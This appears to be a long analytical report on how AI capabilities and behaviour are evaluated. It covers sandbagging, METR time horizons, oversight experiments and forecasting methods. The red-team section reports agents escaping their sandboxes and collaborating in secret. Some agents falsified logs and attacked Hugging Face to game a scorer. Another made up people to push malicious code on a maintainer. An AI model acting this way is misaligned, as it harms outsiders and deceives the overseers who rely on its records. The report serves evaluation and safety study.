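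More tries don't help much against sandbagging. The formula assumes that each failure is partly bad luck, but a model that always withholds its best work will fail every try for the same reason. Further training may help more, because it can reward correct answers regardless of why the model was withholding them. Testers can also look for odd patterns, such as a model that fails easy questions on a dangerous subject but answers harder ones on a related, harmless subject. Such a pattern would be grounds for suspicion but not proof, because models' abilities are uneven anyway.

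Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR examined whether the model was strategically underperforming on tests. An AI review of the model's written reasoning helped METR judge that this was unlikely (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). The review also found many cases of cheating, which would have raised the scores. OpenAI's answers to a list of questions gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading. These checks rely on the model writing down its real reasons and on OpenAI answering accurately.

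Sandbagging is harder to detect than to anticipate. A tester who pictures an AI as a sped-up human should think of it quite easily, because people throw games to lower their ranking and hide skills to avoid extra work.

### How to calculate a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon, its best-known measure of AI ability, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It calculates the horizon at a 50% success rate in four steps:

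1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For times of one hour and four hours, this gives two hours.
2. The model attempts each task six times, using software that METR has chosen and adjusted on a separate set of tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the human time, t: ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.
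4. The time horizon is the value of t at which the curve reaches 50%. There the left-hand side is zero, so log₂ t = α/β.

The number α reflects the model's ability, and β reflects how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If α is 6, β is 1 and t is in minutes, the 50% horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. At an 80% success rate, the log-odds of success are 1.39, so log₂ t is 4.61 and the horizon is about 25 minutes.

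By early 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 took people eight hours or more, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It then added much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, roughly twice as fast as LEAP's experts had expected in the spring. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

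AI models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. In one task, they designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because a task that some professionals fail is harder than it looks from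 the successful times alone.

### A scale marked in human hours

METR's page explains that a model's time horizon, which is measured in human working time, describes the difficulty of the tasks. Many people misread a 27-hour horizon as meaning that the model can be left alone to work from Monday morning until Thursday. A model usually finishes a task several times faster than a person would, and a model with a two-hour horizon can't do everything that a person can do in two hours.

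METR can measure AI ability by how long tasks take people without assuming that a model does those tasks the way people do. It only has to assume that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, and researchers can check that.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's 228 software tasks was for AI systems from the systems' own successes and failures, then compared that difficulty with the time humans needed. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but it predicted almost nothing between about 2 and 30 minutes, because tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to get from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. AISI's finding that longer tasks need more tokens is separate evidence that human time captures something about the work.

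The time a task takes people is a poorer guide to AI success in other domains. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work by METR in which it had little connection with AI success at understanding videos, which fits models' trouble with counting mugs and following loops. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. An evaluator who assumed that a 27-hour horizon in software applied to everything else would be wrongly expecting AI abilities to be correlated as they are in people.

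The scale also can't rate a task that people can't do in practice. METR had no valid human time for 29% of its tasks, in some cases because too few people had succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. Such an estimate assumes that a person would eventually finish the task, which is reasonable for a long programming job. An estimate for proving the Riemann hypothesis would mean little, because mathematicians have failed to prove it in more than 160 years. A time horizon could therefore keep rising smoothly without showing that a system had become qualitatively smarter.

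Equal steps on the time-horizon scale also don't necessarily mean equal gains in ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has that property, including ordinary test scores. Words like "exponential" therefore need care, but the time horizon is no worse than the alternatives in this respect. People who have never seen the tasks can still understand hours, and METR can add tasks when models start to complete all the existing ones, as it has now done twice in a year.

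A more serious complaint is that the horizons are far too long. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares them with figures OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons on METR's scale are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because he had to convert scores from a different index to get the METR figures, but only an enormous conversion error would remove the difference.

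He attributes it to the use of tasks that a computer can mark, which are tidier than most office work. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, and has found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. So a test can underestimate a model's ability on the kind of task it contains and still overestimate how useful the model would be in an office. For safety, it matters whether a dangerous task is more like a test task or office work. Breaking into a computer, unlike running a criminal organisation for a year, has the clear goal and quick feedback of a test task.

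### Imagination, money and access

Nobody appears to have measured how much of the elicitation gap comes from a failure of imagination, but the separate causes give some idea.

Runs with large token budgets are surprisingly cheap, so saving money may not fully explain why evaluators set small ones. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of about $10 a run, and a maximum below $60, with a limit of 50 million tokens. At $10 each, five runs at each of the 71 security tasks that McFadyen and colleagues analysed would cost about $3,550. A government institute can afford that, but the cost grows with every model, task and repeat, and would be much higher for tasks that take people weeks.

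AISI gives a better explanation for the small budgets. Until about November 2025, models tended to get stuck early, so extra tokens mostly added cost. Evaluators set sensible token limits for those models, then kept the same limits for newer models that could use 10 to 50 times as many tokens. This was the same kind of mistake made by the forecasters who started from last year's revenue. If anything, picturing a human would have helped the evaluators. McFadyen and colleagues compare a small budget to testing an expert under severe time pressure, and few people would judge an expert's ability at a 20-hour job by stopping her after two hours. Even a very fast expert would have to go through all the steps.

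Lack of time and access limits even imaginative evaluators. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model's time horizon, partly because equipment breaks and people have to review suspicious runs. It skips some models. An outside group can't train a model further unless the company that made it allows this or has published the weights.

Asking a model to think step by step required no extra training or special access, yet on many tests it improved results as much as using more than nine times the computing would have. Models had the ability before people knew how to bring it out. This was a failure of imagination, but thinking of AI as a sped-up human would not have caused it. Teachers tell pupils to think step by step, and textbooks provide solved examples, so people who treated the model more like a person would have found both kinds of prompt sooner.

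Thinking of a model as a person is more likely to mislead testers about repeated tries. An examiner can't have a job applicant answer the same question 100 times with no memory of the earlier answers, and would learn little from one correct answer even if that were possible. A tester who thinks of a model as an exam candidate may give it one try and record the result, but an attacker can run a thousand copies and use whichever succeeds. This part of the gap best fits the sped-up-human model, but a single try is also the cheapest and most common way to run a test, so using one doesn't show what the tester had in mind.

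An elicitation gap alone is therefore poor evidence that evaluators pictured a fast human. The gap can also be measured only on tasks that someone thought to set. AISI could discover that its token budget was too small because it already had the security tasks and could rerun them with more tokens. If a model has a dangerous ability that none of the tasks require, neither a larger budget nor a better prompt will reveal it.

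## Red-team exercises and incidents: what human testers found and what they missed

Red-teamers are supposed to think of dangers that no existing test covers. Sometimes they imagine a person who wants to misuse a model, such as a criminal who needs help with a scam. Other times they imagine a model that causes harm on its own while pursuing a task for someone who means no harm.

Testers who imagine what a criminal would do may wrongly assume that the criminal thinks as they do, but they are at least imagining another human. Even playing a human attacker gets harder as models improve. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) found that language models standing in for human testers do worse once the target is more capable than they are, although the study tested no people.

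Until recently, testers who imagined the model itself as the adversary had little to check their ideas against. In 2026, several organisations published accounts of AI agents that took harmful actions against outsiders during tests. These accounts let readers compare what testers had prepared for with what happened.

### Catching a model's mistakes

People find it hard to catch a model's honest mistakes, which should be easier than catching a model that works against its testers. A 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues had seemed encouraging, because people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model alone. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the records of those conversations to find out why people with the model did better.

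On a test of factual knowledge, people sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before giving a correct answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. They did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone. Suppose someone is certain of the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model gets 70% right, both on those questions and on the rest. If she answers the 40% herself and copies the model on the rest, she scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 82%. She beats the model by 12 points because she knew some answers it got wrong, even though she couldn't spot its errors on the other questions. With a model that gets 98% right, the same strategy gains less than one point, and it gains nothing on questions that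 no person can answer.

The link between long conversations and wrong answers doesn't prove that people used this strategy, since they would ask more about questions they found hard anyway. The link also didn't appear in the experiment's other task, in which people answered questions about long stories without enough time to read them. Nobody could have known those answers beforehand, so the strategy can't explain any success on that task.

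Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer unaided. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, or translation from Lojban, an invented language. In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each after chatting with GPT-3.5. In the second, 106 British freelancers worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI.

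| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 75% |
| People chatting with GPT-3.5 | 69% |
| People chatting with GPT-3.5 who also saw its arguments for both answers | 73% |
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People who saw GPT-4's answer and did research | 74% |
| People who also had GPT-4's suggestions on what to research | 73% |

In the first experiment, people who simply chatted with the model did significantly worse than the model. In the second, participants each did about 16 hours of research but were no more accurate than someone who had copied every answer. GPT-4's suggestions made no clear difference. Specialists reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% would help a non-expert find the right answer.

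Participants also became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after doing their research. Their confidence in its right answers rose more, so the research was of some use. But many who found nothing that contradicted the model took this as a sign that it was right. One wrote that they had no choice but to lean towards its answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

Agreeing with GPT-4 was reasonable, since the researchers had told participants that it was right most of the time. But a checker who always agrees catches no errors. The chess players in Lebanon too often kept their own answers against a master's advice, perhaps because they had some skill of their own to trust. People in both experiments had trouble telling good answers from bad ones.

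These results come from old models and from people working outside their own fields. A surgeon would presumably have caught more of the errors about surgery. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple forms of help, and the second experiment could have missed an improvement smaller than about four questions in 48. They also raise the concern that even well-trained judges may assume that a model competent in many areas is also competent, or trustworthy, in the one they are checking. This bears directly on the sped-up-human model, since these judges would be expecting abilities to go together, and good behaviour to come with them.

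### Isolated agents that found one another

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, an AI agent is given a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, an enclosed environment that was supposed to isolate it from the internet and the other agents.

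OpenAI had designed its controls to stop unauthorised network traffic and visits to prohibited sites, and to let staff trace what a model did online. These are reasonable precautions against a single agent straying from its task. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and broke into parts of its systems.

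The Decoder reported soon afterwards that the agents had wanted to steal solutions to the test, and OpenAI's technical report still describes them as looking for solutions. METR's investigators concluded instead that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden data for any task. But they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them if they had not used the intended weakness.

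As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have submitted what they had and received full marks. Someone who knew exactly how capable the agents were, and how strongly they pursued a high score, would still not have predicted the attack without knowing about this false assumption. Human cheats can make the same kind of mistake. A student who wrongly thinks the examiner will read the working as well as the answer has a reason to fake the working too.

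The human comparison would also have warned testers about the messages, since exam supervisors know that candidates will pass notes if they can. By July, though, OpenAI hardly needed a comparison. Its report describes a series of warnings:

- **12–13 May:** During training, agents left notes for one another in the shared store, and other agents found them.
- **Around 26 May:** Agents used information from these notes to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access.
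- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board, and advised that the run did not have to stop.
- **4–5 July:** Heavy use by the agents put the store out of action. Staff discovered that agents had taken control of it.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed the tests after making repairs.
- **8 July:** Agents started a new message board.

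Some of OpenAI's staff had more than once seen agents passing messages before the attack, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents had not understood that there was a message board or why it mattered. Large organisations often fail to pass on information, and the sped-up-human model does not explain this failure.

Details from OpenAI also help explain the agents' behaviour. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, probably because many were impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks they carried the habit over to unapproved channels.

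### A crowd of people, or of copies

Much of what METR describes resembles how people work on a large project. Agents divided up the work and asked one another for help. One of them sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. They agreed on ways to claim a shared resource or veto a plan, and after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages. The rules sometimes failed. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when it received none.

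METR thinks the group reached some goals that no single agent of similar ability would have reached, even with much more time. That fits Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence better than his speed or quality forms, though these agents were far less capable than anything he had in mind. OpenAI similarly advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, or that the attention and coordination of individual attackers will limit it.

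The agents differed from a human crowd in at least two ways. First, they were unusually unanimous in joining the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% soon took part, although they recognised that the attack was outside their task. Second, some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing but would give the others useful information. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers that were about to run out of computing budget anyway.

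People also make sacrifices for a group, but a person who fails an exam has to live with the result, while an agent's run ends when it submits its answer. The agents may have been unanimous simply because about 95% of them were copies of one experimental model, so an argument that persuaded one was likely to persuade the rest. METR suggests this may also be why agents understood messages that seemed too short to make sense.

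The sped-up-human model does include copies, and a thousand copies of one person might well behave like this. But no tester has met such a group, so they may picture a department of different people and expect a few of them to object or tell a manager. Someone relying on the human comparison would have thought of most of the methods used here but underestimated how readily the group would act together.

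METR based these findings on six days that three investigators spent at OpenAI, which set the scope of the work and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so AI agents did most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that had taken part in the attack. METR warns that the agents made mistakes and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were.

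### A test that reached real people

Later that month, AISI was testing seven models on simulated computer networks. It gave the agents access to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to match what a capable human attacker could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 then tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change.

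The maintainer refused. A member of the public was also suspicious of the code and opened it only inside a protected environment. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the tests within about an hour. The investigation found no resulting harm to anyone.

AISI identified 19 actions against outsiders, in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol:

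| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent. This makes the percentages a rough guide at best.

A human attacker might well have done the same. In 2024 engineers discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a widely used free program. Someone had spent about two years winning the maintainer's trust, apparently using fake identities to complain that the maintainer was working too slowly. A red-teamer could have come up with AISI's worst case by asking what a patient criminal would do with Mythos 5 and an internet connection.

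AISI had designed the test with such a criminal in mind as a possible future user of the model. It did not expect the model itself to act like one when told only to solve an exercise. A professional hired to break into a practice network would know to leave bystanders alone without being told. AISI explains that it had not told the agents to avoid real people because such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models trained to behave well.

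If AISI's staff made that assumption because they pictured a human professional, they misjudged what the model would treat as allowed, though its methods were ordinary. It is equally possible that they relied on experience with earlier models, which would be another case of an outdated starting point. Their report says they had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for those models and did not review that decision quickly enough as abilities grew.

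They had reason to expect some kind of cheating. On 21 July, four days before the agent's activity began, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Some agents in the July test had also received faulty instructions, which led them to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution. Others had everything they needed to complete the exercise but still targeted outsiders.

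In August, AISI could not say how far the agent had believed the scenario was fictional. Models often notice that they are being tested. If a person thought the maintainer was a character in a game, lying to him would not be very wrong.

Anthropic has described four incidents in which a mistaken belief played a more obvious part. All four happened in tests built by the same partner. The company's testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but an error in the set-up had connected it to the real internet. Claude treated real computers as practice targets, and a person told the same thing might have done so too, at least until something looked wrong. The testers were also wrong about the set-up, and a better theory of how Claude thinks would not have corrected their mistake.

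Once evaluators have seen a danger, they can test for it without having to imagine it first. By September, AISI had built a simulation to test for unauthorised attacks on software projects, and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried them out more often than the company's earlier models. OpenAI wrote a similar test after the Hugging Face attack. When it gave agents the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT normally uses, they became more than a hundred times less likely to break into systems outside their task. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but it also means a tester who changes a few paragraphs of instructions may be studying quite different behaviour.

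### Surprises from simple programs

Programs far simpler than these models have surprised the people who built them, so these incidents don't necessarily show that the models outwitted their testers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' stories about evolutionary algorithms, including one that built a radio when it was supposed to build a clock circuit.

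One such program was supposed to repair faulty software. It scored each attempted repair by comparing the software's output with a file of correct answers. One attempt deleted the file and produced no output, so the comparison found no differences and the attempt got a perfect score.

In another case, the biologist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. He measured each new mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that reproduced faster than its parent. After a while, reproduction began to speed up again. The organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received inputs that appeared only in the test environment. After Ofria changed the test inputs to match the normal ones, the organisms evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, at random, so many still passed the test.

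If a language model had done this, people would call it sandbagging and might suspect a plan. But these organisms were only a few lines of code each. Any variant that happened to pass the test left more descendants, so no organism had to know that a test existed. Surprising behavior is therefore poor evidence that a system is smarter than its makers. The collection doesn't show how often such surprises happen, because people don't submit cases where a program behaved as expected.

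Unlike Ofria's organisms, the agents at OpenAI formed a theory about how the scorer worked, wrote it down, and designed experiments to test it. That planning shows their intelligence, and it would have done so just as clearly if OpenAI had predicted every step.

The old stories and the new incidents probably share a cause. In both, people knew what they wanted but set up a score that other behaviour could also satisfy. A human employee given a badly worded task usually works out what the manager meant, and often cares about it. Someone who expects an AI system to do the same is still comparing it to a human, though not to an unusually fast or brilliant one. OpenAI found several cases in which training had rewarded models for getting round a faulty task, much as Ofria's test had rewarded organisms that evaded it.

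### What investigators are able to recognise

There is little evidence that the AI systems in the 2026 incidents used methods that no human would have used. They passed notes, invented supporters and faked evidence, all of which people have long done. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents in the Hugging Face attack rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. The systems' methods may resemble human ones simply because the models learned from human writing.

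Investigators may also have found only what they knew how to look for. METR discovered that agents had falsified the record of their own commands in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. All of these were small, obvious trials, such as a command that returned a word it could not have produced. METR could not rule out subtler changes, which would be designed to be harder to see. OpenAI is more confident, and writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors.

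Anthropic's search for further incidents had a similar limit. The company scanned its transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is good evidence that Anthropic did not overlook a fifth incident of the same kind, but Claude would not have reviewed the transcript of a model that caused harm without leaving any of those signs.

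## Predicting AI behaviour with statistics and with other models

An insurer can predict roughly how many of its customers will have a car accident next year without imagining what any of them will be thinking. If evaluators could predict AI systems' behaviour from records in the same way, it would matter less that they can't picture how a system thinks. Researchers have tried this with test results, rare harmful answers and ordinary conversations, and have also asked AI models to make the predictions.

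### Rating what a task demands

A model's average score on a test doesn't reveal which questions it will get wrong. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, developed a way to predict success on individual questions, including kinds of question that the predictor has no results for. It has four steps:

1. GPT-4o rates what each question demands on 18 scales, from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover mental skills such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess.
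2. The model under test answers the questions.
3. For each scale, the researchers plot the model's success rate at each level, leaving out questions that demand more on some other scale. They fit a curve, and the level at which it passes 50% is the model's ability.
4. A random forest, a program that combines many simple decision trees, learns from the ratings and the results to estimate the model's chance of answering a new question correctly.

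In a classic puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the reader has to say where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for how much understanding of other minds it requires and 0 for arithmetic. A model with an ability of 2 at understanding other minds would probably fail, however good it was at arithmetic.

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models on 16,108 questions and scored the predictions by a measure called AUROC. This is the chance that a predictor gave a higher probability of success to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The researchers also trained two predictors that used only the wording of the questions.

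| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model trained on the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Average meaning of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Of the methods compared, the demand ratings worked best on unfamiliar material. On new benchmarks, predicting from the average meaning of the words was no better than guessing. The success rates predicted from the demand ratings were also close to the actual rates, differing by about four percentage points on average even on new benchmarks.

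Prediction accuracy fell most for the reasoning models, which included the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think this is largely because they had too few very hard questions. The best models still succeeded fairly often at level 5, so the data showed little about where they fail. The researchers propose a second set of ratings for levels 5 to 10. That would require someone to judge how much harder a level 9 problem is than a level 7 one, and the mathematicians who forecast progress on the Millennium problems were not good at this.

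The scales draw on human psychology, research on animal minds and AI. The *ADELE technical blog* explains that the researchers assume all cognitive tasks have common ground, which a moderate number of basic abilities can describe in humans, animals and machines. Despite this assumption, the method is more flexible than the sped-up-human model because it doesn't assume that abilities go together as they do in people. The random forest can learn that a model can answer advanced chemistry questions but can't count.

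A forecast based on ratings can't account for differences in performance that the rating scales don't measure. One of the models in Zhou's earlier study could fail at "Add 3913 and 92" and succeed at "3913 + 92 =". The two questions would presumably get the same ratings, and so the same forecast. If a system had an ability that none of the scales describe, its successes and failures on tasks that require that ability would also seem random. This might be a useful warning if evaluators had included such tasks.

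The method predicts whether a model can do a task, but not what the model will do along the way. Predicting whether a particular attempt will fail is also much harder. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) examined programs that read a coding agent's work and predict whether it will fail. When agents attempted the same software repair, these programs had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.61, while knowing only which model was doing the repair gave 0.72. The programs had mostly learned to recognise hard repairs and weak models, which is useful for choosing a model but not for noticing that a particular run is going wrong.

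### From a thousand requests to a million

Some behaviour is so rare that a test may contain no examples of it. If one request in a million produces a dangerous answer, a test of 1,000 random requests will almost certainly find nothing. A service that handles a billion requests a day would produce about a thousand such answers in that time.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, got more information out of a small test by measuring how likely each request was to produce a harmful answer, not only whether it did. A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, so researchers can calculate its chance of writing a particular sentence even if it never does. A request that the model nearly always refuses might still have a 1 in 3,000 chance of producing a harmful answer.

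They then look only at the most dangerous requests. In a sample of 1,000, the highest probability is an estimate of what one request in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest is an estimate of what one in 100 reaches. The researchers fit a line through the top ten and extend it to larger numbers of requests. The line corresponds to this formula:

−ln pₙ = C × n^(−k)

Here, one request in n has a probability of at least pₙ of getting a harmful answer, and C and k are constants the researchers fit to the ten points. As n grows, −ln pₙ shrinks, so the worst request becomes more likely to get a harmful answer.

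Suppose that −ln pₙ is 8 for one request in 100 and 6 for one in 1,000. A tenfold increase in requests has multiplied it by 0.75, and the formula assumes that every further tenfold increase will do the same:

| Number of requests | −ln pₙ | Chance that the worst request works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 8 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 400 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 4.5 | 1 in 90 |
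| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.4 | 1 in 29 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 1 in 13 |

Engineers use related statistics to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The mathematics of extreme values shows that the highest values in large samples tend to follow one of three patterns, whatever the details of the process that produced them. Jones and colleagues assume one of these patterns but did not check that it was the right one in each case.

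Their main test covered requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance, so they could forecast from a few hundred and check the forecast against tens of thousands. Forecasts of the worst request's probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. Only 34% of the forecasts were too low, the kind of error that gives developers a false sense of security.

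The average error was much larger, at about a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must typically have missed by a factor of thousands. Many of these probabilities were so small that even missing by a large factor made little practical difference. But a developer can't tell whether a reassuring forecast is one of the inaccurate ones.

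The method's main weakness is its assumption that future requests will resemble the sample. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when requests differ from the sample, or when attackers adapt after failed attempts. Suppose someone has trained a model to behave badly whenever a request contains a secret phrase. If no request in the sample contains the phrase, the top ten probabilities won't reflect the danger, and neither will the forecast extrapolated from them. The researchers also have to define a harmful behaviour before they can measure its probability, so they can use the method to predict when a known failure will become common enough to matter, but not to discover new kinds of failure.

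### Replaying real conversations

Evaluators can make a sample more representative by taking it from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes conversations between users and an existing model, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rate of each kind is the forecast for that kind after release. Once the model is released, the same checks on real conversations show how accurate the forecast was.

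Replaying real conversations with the new model relies less on the evaluators' imagination, because they don't have to invent the situations. The new model is also less likely to notice that it is being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of records from ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to 5%.

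Williams and colleagues first looked at kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common with a new model. They compared replaying conversations with OpenAI's older test, a collection of prompts that had caused problems before. Where the two could be compared, replaying conversations predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, and the older test did so 54% of the time.

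A much simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, was harder to beat. When the researchers compared it with their own predictions for GPT-5.4, replaying conversations was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no more accurate overall. As in the forecasting tournament of 2022, a no-change forecast does well when little changes, but it can never predict a change. Replaying conversations was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed noticeably.

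The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. This was mostly due to technical differences between the replayed model's environment and the real one. The researchers also found that the method would have revealed this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. They had not been looking for it, so this is some evidence that replaying conversations can uncover failures nobody has thought of.

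The checking model still has to be able to detect failures. It checks replies both before and after release, so a failure it can't detect would be missing from both the forecast and the result, and the forecast would look accurate.

Simulations can also miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including. Old conversations also can't show what a model will do with tools or freedoms that its predecessor never had. The attack on Hugging Face developed over days among hundreds of agents that had found a way to communicate, so no replay of single replies would have included it. For longer work, OpenAI has begun to use a second model to imitate the files and services that an agent would encounter. When another model had to tell real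 records from simulated ones, it picked the wrong one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. But the imitation relies partly on what the old agent did, and the researchers found that this helps less when the new agent acts very differently.

### Asking a model about itself

If a model could accurately describe what it would do, evaluators could ask it about situations too dangerous or expensive to set up. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models have information about themselves that other models lack, by training pairs of models on the same facts about one of them. A typical question was what the second letter of that model's answer to a given prompt would be.

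After training, Llama 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so greater general ability can't explain the result. Similarly, Stockfish plays chess much better than people do but is not very good at predicting their moves.

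The advantage disappeared when the task was to predict whether a model would change its answer under pressure from a user, which is closer to safety testing. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Models also did poorly at predicting features of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

Later results conflict. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models were no better at predicting themselves than at predicting each other after the same training. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the possibility that models predict similar models best, and every model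 is most similar to itself. In that case a model could predict itself best without any special self-knowledge, and a closely related model might do almost as well.

An evaluator mainly needs to know whether the predictions are accurate enough to use. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often 12 models misbehaved or made mistakes in nine sets of tests. They then compared several ways to predict in which situations each model would do so most often, using a correlation score where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

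| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's own forecast, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
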